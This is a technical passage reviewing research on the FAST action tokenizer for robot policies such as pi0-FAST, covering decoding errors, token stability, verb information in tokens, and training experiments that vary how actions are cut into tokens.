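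A token can then stand for a two-byte integer only if a merge has joined its bytes. The fitting routine lists every integer's character in its starting alphabet, but a character above 127 is already split into two bytes when it reaches the merging step. Merges for common integers should happen early. The bytes of a rare integer may never occur together often enough to be merged, and the encoder would then write them as two tokens, neither of which sets a coefficient by itself. A merge could also join the second byte of one integer to the first byte of the next.

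The text software can also block merges, because this type of tokenizer separates letters, digits and punctuation by default before merging. In the example, −50 becomes the digit 6 and 0 becomes the letter h, so the two could never share a token, however often they occurred side by side.

The code allows both effects, but how common they are in FAST+ depends on its smallest integer and on the merges in its vocabulary file, tokenizer.json. A researcher should check that a token decodes to whole integers before labeling it with a joint and a frequency.

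### When the integers don't fill the table

The decoder needs exactly H times D integers, but a policy chooses tokens by their probability and has no built-in count of the slots left. *OAT* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares this with ordinary text. If a language model writes "apple" instead of "a", the output is four characters longer but is still text. Four extra integers in a FAST string mean that it no longer fits the table.

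The user kiddyna, in *Action Decoding Errors*, a discussion on FAST's Hugging Face page, posted a real example. A policy trained on simulated LIBERO tasks had to predict five steps of seven dimensions, or 35 integers. It wrote these 12 tokens:

271, 326, 340, 372, 271, 326, 1512, 1683, 297, 803, 333, 258

The tokens expanded to only 33 integers. The pair 271, 326 appears as the first two tokens and again as the fifth and sixth. In a complete list of integers, the second occurrence would have filled later slots than the first and so set different coefficients.

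None of the 12 tokens affected the motion, so an engineer who looked up token 271 and worked out its wave would be explaining a movement the robot never made. The decoder could not arrange the 33 integers in rows of seven, so it printed an error and replaced every coefficient with zero. A second check would have rejected even 28 integers, because they fill only four of the five required rows.

Errors can also occur at the end of the string. FAST has no "stop" token, so *Best Practice for the FAST Tokenizer* advises users to add one to the policy's vocabulary. This token stands for no integers, but if the policy outputs it too early, the list of integers is too short and the robot loses the entire planned movement.

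In Physical Intelligence's published code for running its policies, the file *tokenizer.py* also returns zeros if the policy's output lacks the text "Action: ". The same file translates between FAST's token numbers and those of PaliGemma, the vision-language model inside π0-FAST, so a token number in a log is ambiguous unless the log also includes the name of the vocabulary. The translation skips the last 128 entries in PaliGemma's vocabulary because they have special uses.

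The zero fallback can badly distort measurements of a token's direct effect. In the toy example, replacing (8,0) with a plain 8 leaves seven integers, so the direct effect is undefined. The official decoder still returns a chunk, with every normalized command at zero. A script that subtracts this chunk from the original would attribute the entire reach and grasp to one token. The script needs to count the integers first and exclude such swaps.

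Failure rates seem to vary widely between policies. In kiddyna's discussion, the developers at Physical Intelligence wrote that policies usually learn the correct length within a few thousand training steps, though occasional errors remain. Kiddyna still saw errors after 40,000 steps. Another user, whose policy used five-step chunks, counted at least three or four failures per 500-step episode, and sometimes more than ten. If the robot executed each chunk in full, it made 100 predictions per episode, so roughly 3% to 10% failed. The developers considered this rather high and suspected that the training data was too narrow or that the robot's surroundings had changed. The FAST policy in *ReAT* failed far more often.

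A third user complained that one wrong token in a string of 20 was enough to make decoding fail, but this happens only when the wrong token differs in length from the right one. Yoo and colleagues found that most single-token swaps still decoded. If a wrong token has the right length, it passes the length check and the robot executes the wrong motion.

### What the robot does with zero coefficients

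If all the coefficients are zero, so are all the normalized commands. The policy's software then converts them back to physical units, where zero corresponds to the midpoint between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data:

x = (P₁ + P₉₉) / 2

If a joint's velocities mostly lie between −0.6 and 0.6 radians per second, the midpoint is 0 and the joint stops. If they mostly lie between −0.4 and 0.6, the midpoint is 0.1 and the joint turns about 6 degrees in one second. Liu, Han and colleagues describe the fallback as doing nothing, and the developers report that the robot usually "just moves a tiny bit". Both descriptions fit policies that command velocities or small displacements.

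The fallback doesn't suit a policy that commands absolute positions. If a joint's training positions run from 0.2 to 1.4 radians, the fallback commands the midpoint, 0.8, wherever the joint is. A joint at 1.3 radians would receive a command to move half a radian. A gripper whose commands run from 0 for open to 1 for closed would receive 0.5, which could make it drop whatever it was holding.

### Padding, trimming and other repairs

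A more lenient decoder can add zeros to a short list or cut off the end of a long one. The developers described this option in the discussion but declined to build it in. They noted in its favor that the first tokens largely determine the overall shape of the motion and tend to be more accurate, because errors accumulate as the policy generates tokens. The risk is that the robot occasionally executes a bad prediction, which, in their words, "can send your robot flying".

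Liu, Han and colleagues reject padding and trimming because a missing integer moves each later coefficient into a neighboring slot, which may belong to another joint. They call this a "spectral shift" and conclude that doing nothing is safer than executing the result. In kiddyna's discussion, however, the developers suggested more lenient decoding as a short-term fix for a policy that failed often, and warned about safety.

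The two positions suit different cases, depending on where integers are missing. Take a 105-integer DROID chunk in which only the first 63 slots contain any nonzero values. If the policy outputs 40 zeros at the end instead of 42, padding restores the intended list exactly, while the official decoder discards the prediction. If the policy leaves out one of the first seven integers, padding leaves dozens of later coefficients in the wrong dimensions. The decoder can't determine from a count of 104 where the missing integer belongs.

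For the same reason, the official check prevents only some spectral shifts. It compares the total number of integers with H times D, so it rejects strings of the wrong length but misses shifts in which a later token makes up for the missing integer. In the toy example, the two replacements cancelled out in the total, so the official decoder would have accepted the list and swung the joint from −0.78 to 1.58.

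In their later paper, Liu and colleagues mention two other options: rejecting invalid strings and constrained decoding. After rejecting a string, the software might have the policy generate another. Under constrained decoding, the software could keep a running count of the integers, block any token too long for the remaining slots, and prevent the policy from stopping until the table is full. This would guarantee a complete list, but not that every integer was in the intended slot.

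The measured effect of a token also depends on how the decoder repairs the list. When a plain 8 replaces (8,0) in the reach-and-grasp example, the official decoder holds both dimensions at zero for all four steps, while a decoder that pads the list produces the sudden joint jump calculated earlier.

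## Measurements on recorded robot motions

A token is a useful name for a motion only if it stays the same when the motion barely changes. Token 271 would be a poor name for a gentle reach if the same reach two millimeters to the left were encoded as three other tokens. Researchers can test this without a policy by encoding recorded motions, altering them slightly and encoding them again. They can also measure how much can be inferred about a motion from its tokens alone.

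### How a small change alters the tokens

A tokenizer divides all possible motions into regions, and every motion in a region gets the same tokens. *Beyond Reconstruction* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) calls the distance from a motion to the nearest edge of its region the token margin. The paper studies tokenizers learned by neural networks, but the idea also applies to FAST, where rounding creates the edges.

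With the usual rounding scale of 10, a coefficient is at most 0.05 from a value at which its rounded integer changes. A chunk has many coefficients, and changing one integer is enough to change a token. If 30 coefficients lie at random distances from these values, the closest is on average only 0.0016 away. In a ten-step chunk, changing one coefficient by that amount alters no command by more than 0.0007, on a scale from −1 to 1.

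Merging can make a small change in one coefficient affect several tokens. Suppose one token stands for 42 zeros in a DROID chunk, and a coefficient in the middle of the run grows from 0.04 to 0.06. Its integer changes from 0 to 1, so the encoder replaces the single token with three: one for a shorter run of zeros, one for the 1, and one for the remaining zeros. No decoded command changes by more than 0.04. The later integers keep their slots because the encoder always fills the whole table, but their tokens move two places later in the string.

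### Adding noise to the commands

Kang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *X-Tokenizer*, measured how often such changes happen. They added random noise to recorded commands, encoded the clean and noisy versions, and computed the word error rate between the two strings. This is the smallest number of substitutions, insertions and deletions that turns one string into the other, divided by the length of the original. For FAST, they used the released FAST+ without refitting it. They compared it with simple binning, a learned tokenizer called RDT2 VQ, and X-Tokenizer, their own learned tokenizer:

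| Tokenizer | Noise with standard deviation 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAST | 0.313 | 0.899 | 1.445 |
| RDT2 VQ | 0.325 | 0.439 | 0.549 |
| 256 bins | 0.454 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| X-Tokenizer | 0.313 | 0.437 | 0.526 |

At the lowest noise level, FAST is tied for the most stable tokenizer. Doubling the noise multiplies its error rate by 4.6, while no other tokenizer's rate rises by more than 70%. The number of edits needed to turn one string into another is at most the number of tokens in the longer string, so an error rate of 1.445 means that the noisy FAST strings were typically at least 44.5% longer than the originals.

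Kang and colleagues attribute the jump to FAST cutting the integers differently. They illustrate this with a single chunk, in which the lowest noise level left the cuts in place and higher levels caused many insertions and deletions. The error rates must come from more than that one chunk, because X-Tokenizer gave it 24 tokens, and a rate of 0.313 would mean about 7.5 edits, which isn't a whole number. Kang and colleagues don't state how many chunks they averaged over.

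FAST's arithmetic can explain why the jump is so sharp. Independent noise at every time step spreads equally over all the coefficients, including those of the fastest waves, which are usually near zero. Suppose a command normally covers a range of 0.4 physical units, so that normalization multiplies it by 5. The three noise levels become 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. A coefficient that was exactly zero then has a 1.2%, 9.6% or 21% chance of rounding to a nonzero integer. A run of 42 zeros would contain about 0.5, 4 or 9 nonzero integers on average, most of which would split the run further.

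This kind of noise affects FAST particularly badly. When two people demonstrate the same reach, one might take a slightly wider arc, which would mainly change the slow waves and leave the long runs of zeros intact. Their motions don't usually differ by independent jitter at each step. The word error rate also counts a change in how the integers are grouped into tokens as a change in content, so two token strings can have a high rate even if nearly all their integers agree. Comparing the integers slot by slot would distinguish a changed motion from a changed grouping.

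Stability also has to be weighed against precision, since a tokenizer that gave every motion the same token would have an error rate of zero. X-Tokenizer's average reconstruction error is 17% higher than FAST's, which may partly explain its stability. But precision can't fully explain FAST's result, because binning has a third of FAST's reconstruction error and its tokens still changed less at the two higher noise levels.

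### The same movement one step later

Shifting a chunk in time is a more natural disturbance than adding noise. Two chunks that start one step apart describe almost the same movement. *ActionCodec* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the paper on ActionCodec2's predecessor, measures the share of positions at which the two chunks' tokens agree and calls it the overlap rate.

A grasp shows why FAST can do badly here. In the four-step example, the gripper's commands were −1, −1, 1, 1 and its integers were 0, −18, 0, 8. If the chunk starts one step later, the commands are −1, 1, 1, 1 and the integers are 10, −13, −10, −5. All four integers differ, although the gripper closes at the same moment. With binning, three of the four tokens would stay the same.

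To test whether overlap matters for learning, Dong and colleagues trained three versions of a learned tokenizer with overlap rates of 26%, 40% and 70%. After 500 training steps, policies using them succeeded in 8.2%, 12.4% and 33.4% of trials on a set of simulated tasks, compared with 2% for a policy using FAST. The three versions had the same vocabulary size and number of tokens, so the comparison is good evidence that stable labels help a policy learn quickly. Dong and colleagues didn't modify FAST, which differs from the other tokenizers in many ways, so their results don't establish that unstable labels lowered its score. With a larger model and 30,000 training steps, a policy using FAST reached 90.6% on the full LIBERO benchmark, compared with 95.5% for one using ActionCodec.

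### How much the first tokens carry

Tokens that change easily can still be informative. *FAST* puts the slow waves first, so the first few tokens should give the outline of the motion. *Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) includes a simple test of this on recordings from RoboCasa, a simulation of household tasks. The researchers encoded each chunk with FAST, then decoded only the first one, three, five or seven tokens. Five were enough for what they call a "reasonable reconstruction".

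A rough count makes this plausible. If each early token stands for about two integers, five tokens cover the means of all seven action dimensions and three of the slowest-wave coefficients, which is enough for the general direction of the arm. But the test averages the error over every dimension and time step, so the score can be good even if the grasp, which depends on faster waves, is blurred. The test also measures the first five tokens together, so it doesn't show how much each one contributes.

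### Reading the verb from the tokens

*Lost in Reconstruction* (Li, Jangir and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a recording's tokens reveal the verb in its instruction, the word that usually describes the motion. It used 27,271 episodes from BridgeV2, in which people steered a robot arm through tabletop tasks and described each task in their own words. The episodes cover 17 verbs, but "move" and "put" account for 65% of them.

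Their measure is mutual information, the amount by which seeing the motion reduces uncertainty about the verb:

I(verb; motion) = H(verb) − H(verb | motion)

H(verb), the uncertainty about the verb before seeing the motion, is 2.717 bits in this dataset. To estimate the uncertainty that remains afterwards, the researchers trained a small neural network to predict the verb and measured its errors on episodes it had not seen. Continuous motion provided 1.26 bits of information about the verb. The first and last camera images provided 1.483 bits, and images and motion together provided 1.542 bits, so motion added only about 0.06 bits to the images.

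Li and colleagues then replaced the continuous motion with tokens, at several levels of compression. The tokens came from binning, from FAST and from a VQ-VAE, a neural network that learns its own set of codes by compressing and rebuilding motions. For all three, the classifier obtained less than 1.26 bits at every level, and generally less as compression increased. The researchers plot FAST's values in bits as a curve. They also give classification scores for particular settings, including SALT, their own tokenizer:

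| Input to the classifier | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous motion | 58.0 | 53.0 |
| 256 bins per dimension | 50.7 | 43.1 |
| FAST, 256 vocabulary entries | 51.1 | 34.8 |
| FAST, 1,024 vocabulary entries | 50.7 | 30.3 |
| VQ-VAE | 54.5 | 37.3 |
| SALT | 58.7 | 39.1 |

Macro-F1 scores each verb separately, counting both missed episodes and false alarms, and averages the 17 scores with equal weight. FAST is about as accurate as binning, but its macro-F1 is much lower, so the rarer verbs must be especially hard to identify from its tokens.

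Some of the missing information is still in the tokens but hard for the classifier to extract, although the paper's title suggests that it is gone. In one test, Li and colleagues gave the classifier the vectors that a trained policy had learned for the FAST tokens, instead of the token numbers. Macro-F1 rose from 30.3% to 36.3%. Each vector is a fixed replacement for one token number, so it can't contain anything about a new episode that the number didn't, and the verb information behind the six-point gain must already have been in the tokens.

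### Verbs and single tokens

These scores come from classifying all the tokens of an episode together. An episode lasts about 37 time steps, and FAST uses roughly seven tokens per eight steps, so the classifier received about 30 tokens at once. A high score would therefore not have meant that any one of them stood for "push".

Li and colleagues also tested individual tokens by counting the verbs of the episodes in which each vocabulary entry appeared, then using these counts to guess the verbs of new episodes. With FAST, the guesses were right 35.0% of the time, compared with about 33% for always guessing "move", so this method gets almost no information about the verb from single FAST tokens. The classifier given whole FAST strings was right about half the time, which suggests that most of the usable information is in how the tokens combine.

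The same method did better with learned codes. Using only the first two of the seven codes in each chunk, it was right 43.6% of the time with the VQ-VAE and 46.3% with SALT. "Flip" episodes accounted for 98% of one SALT code's uses. The most selective FAST tokens were associated with "put" and "sweep", and FAST used many general-purpose tokens for the motions that SALT marked as "flip".

The count is somewhat unfair to FAST because it pools all uses of a vocabulary entry, even though an entry's effect depends on its starting slot. Counting each combination of entry and starting slot separately would be a better test. The simplest version would use only the first token of each chunk, which always starts at slot 0.

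### From verbs to successful policies

SALT is a VQ-VAE that is also trained so that a frozen language model can reproduce the episode's instruction from its codes. Li and colleagues trained three small policies that differed only in their tokenizer and ran each 96 times in simulation. The FAST policy succeeded in 31.2% of the runs, the plain VQ-VAE policy in 42.7% and the SALT policy in 71.9%.

The policies succeeded 30 times with FAST, 41 times with the VQ-VAE and 69 times with SALT. The difference of 11 between FAST and the VQ-VAE could be chance, but SALT's lead of 28 over the VQ-VAE is too large for that. It is less clear that verb information explains this lead. SALT's macro-F1 on token numbers is less than two points above the VQ-VAE's, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that better-organized codes cause better policies.

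The FAST policy was also at a disadvantage because Li and colleagues, to give all three tokenizers a similar budget, fitted a version of FAST that compresses the 56 integers of an eight-step chunk into about seven tokens. Pertsch and colleagues needed 20 tokens for 35 integers from the same dataset. Li and colleagues' version probably rounds much more coarsely, and its reconstruction error was 41% higher than that of the VQ-VAE. The policy's 31.2% is therefore weak evidence of how FAST performs at its usual settings.

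*ActionPiece* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite order. It trained the same policy with several tokenizers, and FAST scored slightly higher than a standard learned tokenizer on LIBERO, with 92.1% against 90.9%. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera position, lighting and other conditions, FAST scored 64.3% and the learned tokenizer 60.4%. The paper's own tokenizer, also called ActionPiece, scored highest on both, with 94.8% and 68.8%. In both papers, the paper's own tokenizer scored highest, and FAST's rank among the others depended on the setup.

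### Do similar motions stay similar?

Lian and colleagues also propose a measure of how well a tokenizer preserves the differences between similar motions. For each recorded chunk, they find the 32 most similar chunks and rank them by a distance that accounts for translation, rotation and the gripper. They then encode and decode all the chunks, rank the same 32 again, and compute the correlation between the two rankings. The average correlation over all chunks is the physical rank consistency, which is 1 when encoding and decoding leave every ranking unchanged.

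Rounding alone can reverse which of two motions is closer to a third. Suppose three motions differ in only one coefficient, which is 4.4, 4.6 and 5.4 after scaling. The second motion is much closer to the first than to the third. After rounding, the values are 4, 5 and 5, so the second motion is identical to the third and a full step from the first. If a robot needed the small difference between the second and third motions to line up a grasp, that difference would be lost even if its policy predicted every token correctly.

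The standard learned tokenizer scored 0.902 for consistency and ActionPiece scored 0.953. In their tables, Lian and colleagues report this score only for variants of their own design, not for FAST. Across 55 combinations of tokenizer and benchmark, consistency correlated with policy success somewhat more strongly than reconstruction accuracy did, with rank correlations of 0.681 and 0.544. One exception was a variant that scored lower than the standard tokenizer, at 0.889, but raised success on LIBERO from 90.9% to 94.3%.

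Chen and colleagues studied 22 learned tokenizers and found that reconstruction accuracy mattered even less. Large errors ruined a policy, but once the error was small enough, reducing it further didn't reliably help. Within one group of tokenizers, those with larger errors tended to do better.

Rank consistency has a more basic limitation as a measure of what a token means, because it compares decoded motions and ignores the tokens. Raising FAST's rounding scale from 10 to 100 would bring its consistency closer to 1, because the decoded motions would be almost exact. But the rounding edges would be ten times closer together, so the same small disturbance would change far more integers and make the tokens for a motion less stable.

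### Recorded strings and the strings a policy writes

Apart from the policy trials, all these measurements use token strings that an encoder made from motions a person had already performed with the arm. In π0-FAST, the policy generates the tokens first, and they are then decoded into movement. A code that occurs in "flip" episodes 98% of the time is good evidence that someone was flipping something, but counts from recordings cannot show whether a policy that generated a different code would have stopped flipping.

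Chen and colleagues compared the token sequences their policies produced during simulated tasks with those in the encoded demonstrations. The policies routinely produced new combinations, some of which still decoded to usable motions. FAST allows even more new combinations, because its decoder accepts many segmentations of a motion that its encoder never produces. The tokens that usually appear around a given token in the recordings may therefore be a poor guide to what that token does in the string a robot executes.

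## Training experiments that change how actions are cut into tokens

The boundaries between FAST tokens don't affect the decoded motion, but they could still affect how well a policy learns, because it is trained on the tokens. Several teams have trained policies on actions divided into tokens in different ways and compared how often the robot succeeds. The choice of division changes the success rate, most clearly when there are few demonstrations. These results are evidence about how easily a policy learns to produce the tokens, not about what a single token means.

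### Leaving out the merges

The simplest change is to skip byte-pair encoding (BPE) and give every integer its own token. Pertsch and colleagues trained policies this way for table clearing and shirt folding, and these policies scored between those trained with full FAST and those trained with binning. The paper plots the scores but doesn't give the numbers, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

The FAST paper attributes the result to the large number of zeros. The cosine transform concentrates most of the information in a few coefficients, which gives the policy more to learn from than binned commands do. But training counts each token equally, including the zeros. Suppose 60 of the 700 integers in a shirt-folding chunk are nonzero. A policy that always predicts zero would be right 91% of the time, but the robot would do nothing useful. Merging turns the 640 zeros into far fewer tokens, so the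 nonzero integers account for a larger share of what the policy has to predict.

The extra tokens also slow the robot down. At π0-FAST's usual speed, generating 700 tokens would take around ten seconds or more. Delay alone can make a policy fail more often. Dong and colleagues tested one trained ActionCodec2 policy in a simulation that kept running while the policy computed. With the same policy and tokens, the robot succeeded in 91.0% of trials when it received each action as soon as that action's tokens were ready, and in 73.1% when it had to wait for the whole chunk.

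FAST tokens are much easier to interpret without merging, because a token's position in the string is also its slot. However, the unmerged tokens were harder for the policy to learn.

Removing BPE changes the length of the string, the share of zeros and the speed at once. Dong and colleagues ran a narrower test, packing the same motion symbols into tokens in two ways. Ordinary BPE gave 94.3% success on the simulated LIBERO tasks, and their own order-free merging gave 96.9%. Both methods preserve the symbols exactly, so the difference can't come from a loss of precision.

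However, these symbols describe single steps rather than waves. Each method also has only one score, and retraining the same policy can change its success rate by more than 2.6 points. When Chen and colleagues trained one small policy with ten random seeds, its success rate on the hardest of three tasks ranged from 44% to 61%.

### Training on many cuts of the same motion

*TOAST* cuts the same motion into tokens differently each time the policy sees it in training, because a policy with few demonstrations might otherwise overfit to the encoder's particular cuts.

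They kept FAST's cosine transform and rounding but replaced BPE with a unigram tokenizer. Instead of building up from single integers, the unigram method starts from a large collection of candidate runs, gives each a probability, and discards the least useful until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size, here 512. It always keeps the single integers, so it can encode any chunk. The probability of a token string t is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

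P(t) = p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₙ)

The tokenizer can then rank all the ways to cut a list. During training, it considers the 64 most probable strings and picks one at random, with probability proportional to P(t)^α. The choice is nearly even when α is small and almost always the most probable string when α is large.

The three zeros in the reach and grasp show how this works. Suppose 0 has a probability of 0.2, (0,0) has 0.1 and (0,0,0) has 0.05. The four possible cuts then have these chances:

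| Cut | P(t) | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | 0.05 | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| (0,0), 0 | 0.02 | 20% | 24% | 25% |
| 0, (0,0) | 0.02 | 20% | 24% | 25% |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.008 | 8% | 15% | 23% |

The researchers used α = 0.1 in simulation and 0.5 on the real robot. They sampled cuts only during training. On the robot, the policy generates a single token string greedily, as usual.

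To isolate the effect of sampling, they also trained policies with the same unigram tokenizer but one fixed cut for each action sequence. They included two BPE tokenizers, the released FAST+ and a version of FAST that they fitted to the same recordings as their own tokenizer, with a 512-entry vocabulary. The table gives success rates on LIBERO, in percent, for policies trained on all or part of the demonstrations. Each rate is an average over three trained policies, with 2,000 trials each.

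| Tokenizer | All data | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram, random cuts | 91.4 | 84.9 | 75.3 | 60.2 | 42.8 |
| Unigram, one fixed cut | 90.9 | 82.7 | 69.8 | 55.0 | 36.0 |
| FAST, refitted | 92.4 | 83.8 | 71.3 | 55.7 | 34.4 |
| FAST+ | 85.7 | 59.4 | 40.6 | 30.1 | 17.8 |

Random cuts raise success by only half a point, which could be chance, when all the demonstrations are used, but by 6.8 points with a sixteenth of them. That gain grew to 11.9 points when the researchers built the vocabulary from the LIBERO demonstrations, probably because more of its tokens matched the motions, giving more plausible ways to cut them.

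The gap between the two BPE versions is even larger. Both put the slow waves first, but FAST+ has four times as many vocabulary entries, learned from many kinds of robots. With few demonstrations, a policy may see many of those entries too rarely to learn when to use them. Pertsch and colleagues had found that FAST+ performed about as well as tokenizers fitted to each dataset, so the choice of vocabulary seems to matter much more in some settings than in others.

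On a real arm, the team trained policies for four tasks with 60 to 200 demonstrations each. Policies trained with random cuts succeeded 50.8% of the time, 15.8 points more than with a fixed cut and 20 points more than with FAST+. Policies trained on one cut often failed at precise movements, such as grasping the rim of a plate or reaching a drawer handle. Grocery bagging was the only task without a large gain. The robot experiments also differed from the simulation in their tasks and action format, so the researchers don't attribute the larger gain to scarce data alone.

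These results are good evidence that cutting actions into tokens the same way every time can limit a policy's performance. They don't show that the cuts in π0-FAST limit performance as much, because π0-FAST uses BPE and the sampling experiments used the unigram tokenizer. The experiments did not include BPE-dropout, a method from language modeling that skips some merges at random, which would have tested the idea on BPE directly.

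### When a policy learns the cut as well as the motion

The *TOAST* researchers also measured how strongly a trained policy prefers one cut. For each chunk in 100 demonstrations that the policy had not seen, they computed its loss on the usual string and on 63 other strings for the same integers. The loss is higher when the policy gives the string a lower probability. They then subtracted the loss on the usual string from the average loss on the others:

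Δ = L_alternatives − L_usual

A policy sensitive only to the motion would have a Δ near zero. Δ was almost zero when the policy trained with random cuts, but large at every amount of training data when it trained with one fixed cut. With an eighth of the data, the random-cut policy also had a lower loss on the usual string (1.146) than the policy trained only on that string (1.252), so its small Δ did not come from doing worse on the usual string.

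A policy trained on one way of cutting actions into tokens has therefore learned that way of cutting as well as the motion. Some of this was inevitable, because training rewards the policy for giving all its probability to the encoder's token string. But the preference also carried over to new demonstrations, so the policy must have learned something general about where the boundaries fall rather than only memorizing strings.

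The encoder for the toy BPE vocabulary merges pairs of adjacent zeros, so it writes a lone 0 only when the next integer isn't 0 or the list ends. A policy trained on its output can learn that another zero never follows a lone 0. If someone then gives the policy the reach and grasp with the zeros written separately, it will assign the second 0 a very low probability, even though the motion is the same one it would have produced.

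In this example, the token boundary gives the policy information that the decoder never uses. But the researchers only scored strings they had supplied. They didn't make the robot continue from an unusual tokenization, so a large Δ doesn't show that the arm would have moved differently.

### Which integers come first

The papers use different names for the two orders in which the integers can be listed. Pertsch and colleagues arrange the coefficients in a table with a row for each action dimension and a column for each frequency. They call FAST's order "column-first" and the alternative "row-first". *TOAST* calls these orders "timestep-major" and "dimension-major", respectively.

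| Name in terms of the table | Other name | What comes first | Reach and grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column-first | Timestep-major | The slowest wave of every dimension | 8, 0, −4, −18, 0, 0, 0, 8 |
| Row-first | Dimension-major | All the waves of one dimension | 8, −4, 0, 0, 0, −18, 0, 8 |

The term "timestep-major" fits binning, where each column is a moment in time. After the cosine transform, the columns are frequencies, so the list is no longer in time order. The released code also stores the table with rows and columns swapped, so the order the paper calls column-first is row by row in the code.

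Pertsch and colleagues report that column-first ordering makes the robot's behavior more stable, but they give no numbers. Liu and colleagues also argue for putting coarse information first. Their learned tokenizer, which does this, scored 56.3% on LIBERO's long tasks, compared with 48.2% for another learned tokenizer without that ordering. Neither tokenizer uses BPE. In the same experiments, FAST did worse than binning on three of four simulated benchmarks, so a good order is not enough by itself. FAST may have done worse partly because some token strings could not be decoded and the team rejected them.

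*TOAST* compares row-first and column-first order directly. With random cuts and all the LIBERO data, the two scored about the same, at 91.4% and 91.3%. With a sixteenth of the data, row-first scored 42.8% and column-first scored 36.0%.

I don't think this result settles the matter, though it appears to contradict the FAST paper. The new experiments measured success, not stability, on an arm that takes 10 commands per second, while FAST's hardest tasks used two arms at 50. The effect of order also depends on how the tokenizer makes its cuts. With an eighth of the data and one fixed cut, the unigram policy scored 55.0% with row-first order and 48.0% with column-first. The refitted FAST, which is also column-first, scored 55.7%. It uses the same rounding, vocabulary size and source recordings as the column-first unigram version, and differs only in using BPE to make the cuts. The paper doesn't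 include a score for row-first BPE, which would complete the comparison.

The tie at full data is the more useful result for interpreting tokens. On a seven-dimension arm, a two-integer token at the start of a column-first list sets the average commands of two dimensions, while one at the start of a row-first list sets the average and the slowest wave of a single dimension. The policies succeeded equally often despite this difference, so high success is not evidence that FAST's tokens group the joints in a way that is natural for the task.

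### Cosine waves against patterns learned from data

*Beyond Reconstruction Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests the representation by changing what the encoded numbers describe while keeping the division into tokens simple. Its Temporal-DCT tokenizer deliberately omits BPE. It keeps only the mean and the slowest wave of each of seven action dimensions over 16 steps, rounds each of these 14 coefficients to one of 256 levels, and writes each as one token. A token's position therefore always identifies its action dimension and whether it encodes the mean or the slowest wave.

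They compared it with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the 14 patterns that account for most of the variation in the demonstrations. One PCA pattern can involve several dimensions, such as lowering the hand while turning it. PCA reproduced the recorded motions with 8.3% less squared error than Temporal-DCT, but its tokens were harder to predict:

| | PCA | Temporal-DCT |
|---|---|---|
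| Entropy per token | 6.67 bits | 5.92 bits |
| Policy's loss per token, one task | 3.513 | 3.419 |
| Success on trained tasks, average of three seeds | 83.2% | 86.2% |

Entropy measures how uncertain a token is, and perplexity expresses that uncertainty as a number of equally likely choices. Perplexity was 12.5% to 20.7% lower for Temporal-DCT. The difference in loss means that the policy gave the correct token about 10% more probability on average with Temporal-DCT. The losses are comparable because both tokenizers produce 14 tokens from a vocabulary of 256. Dong and colleagues warn that losses are not directly comparable between tokenizers with different vocabularies and string lengths.

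The success rates come from 3,500 simulated trials, including 500 with a third tokenizer, but they are weaker evidence than so many trials would usually provide. Temporal-DCT beat PCA by 6.2 and 5.3 points in two of the three training runs and trailed it by 2.7 in the other. PCA did better on five of the nine trained tasks, and Temporal-DCT's average was higher because it led by 18 points on each of two others. Yang and colleagues treat the overall gap as descriptive.

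The third tokenizer, a neural network called an autoencoder, had the smallest reconstruction error of the three. But in the one run that included it, it came second with 82.7%, compared with 86.2% for Temporal-DCT and 80.0% for PCA. Changing one of its tokens by four levels moved the decoded motion about 28% further than the same change did with the other two, so a small mistake by the policy could cause a larger error in the robot's motion.

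These experiments support the idea that cosine coefficients can be easier to predict than a more accurate description of the same motion, but they don't test FAST's merged tokens.

### Wrong tokens that decode to usable motions

Chen and colleagues found that comparing a policy's tokens with those of a demonstration can be a very misleading way to find the policy's mistakes. Their learned tokenizers all encode each chunk as eight tokens, without BPE, and every string decodes to some motion. At least 96.2% of the strings that the policies generated by greedy decoding differed from the encoded demonstration, excluding two cases in which the tokenizer had collapsed to just two strings.

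The researchers then restricted the policies to token strings that occurred in the training data. Success fell by an average of 19.7, 14.7 and 17.6 points on the three tasks, whereas it should have risen if unfamiliar strings had been the problem. The policies had been combining familiar tokens into new strings that often worked better than the nearest strings in the training data.

Since mismatches are so common, the team tried to make them less harmful. Their first method, Token Perturbation, replaces some of a motion's tokens with similar ones while training the tokenizer, and trains its decoder to produce the original motion. A second method makes the tokens easier for a policy to predict. When the robot executed four steps at a time, average success on the Robomimic benchmark rose from 65.4% to 72.0% with perturbation alone, 73.8% with the second method alone, and 74.5% with both. On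 two real-robot tasks, using both methods added an average of 36.7 points.

Random cuts give the policy different tokens for exactly the same motion, whereas Token Perturbation changes the motion that a token string decodes to, so that a wrong token does less damage. Token Perturbation can't be applied to FAST in this form because the inverse cosine transform is fixed and has nothing to train.

Counting mismatched tokens could be even more misleading for FAST, because splitting the same integers into different tokens, which is harmless, would count as the same error as a missing integer that makes the robot lose the whole action chunk.

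### Tokens that identify more than they set

An experiment with plain binning shows how much a token's usefulness to a policy can differ from its direct effect. Chen and colleagues binned chunks of eight steps and seven dimensions, which takes 56 tokens per chunk. They then trained a policy to predict only the first eight tokens, and software filled in the other 48 from a table of demonstrations.

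In the training data, the first eight tokens almost always determined the rest, with 179,621 different beginnings and 179,622 different complete strings. The shortened policy wrote only the first eight tokens, and software looked up the rest in a table. In the robot simulation, those eight tokens rarely matched an entry exactly, so the software used the closest one. The policy still succeeded in 51.0% of trials when the robot executed four steps at a time, compared with 67.7% for a policy that wrote all 56 tokens. The shortened policy's success rate fell to 28.1% when the robot executed all eight steps.

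Those eight tokens encode only the commands for all seven dimensions at the first step and one dimension at the second. If the gripper closes at the end of the chunk, none of them encodes that command. About half the time, they were still enough to find a stored motion that completed the task.

FAST's first tokens may help a policy because they set the slow waves, because they narrow down which tokens should follow, or both. A higher success rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Telling them apart requires changing a token in a trained policy and seeing what happens to the motion.

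## Replacing tokens in a running pi0-FAST policy

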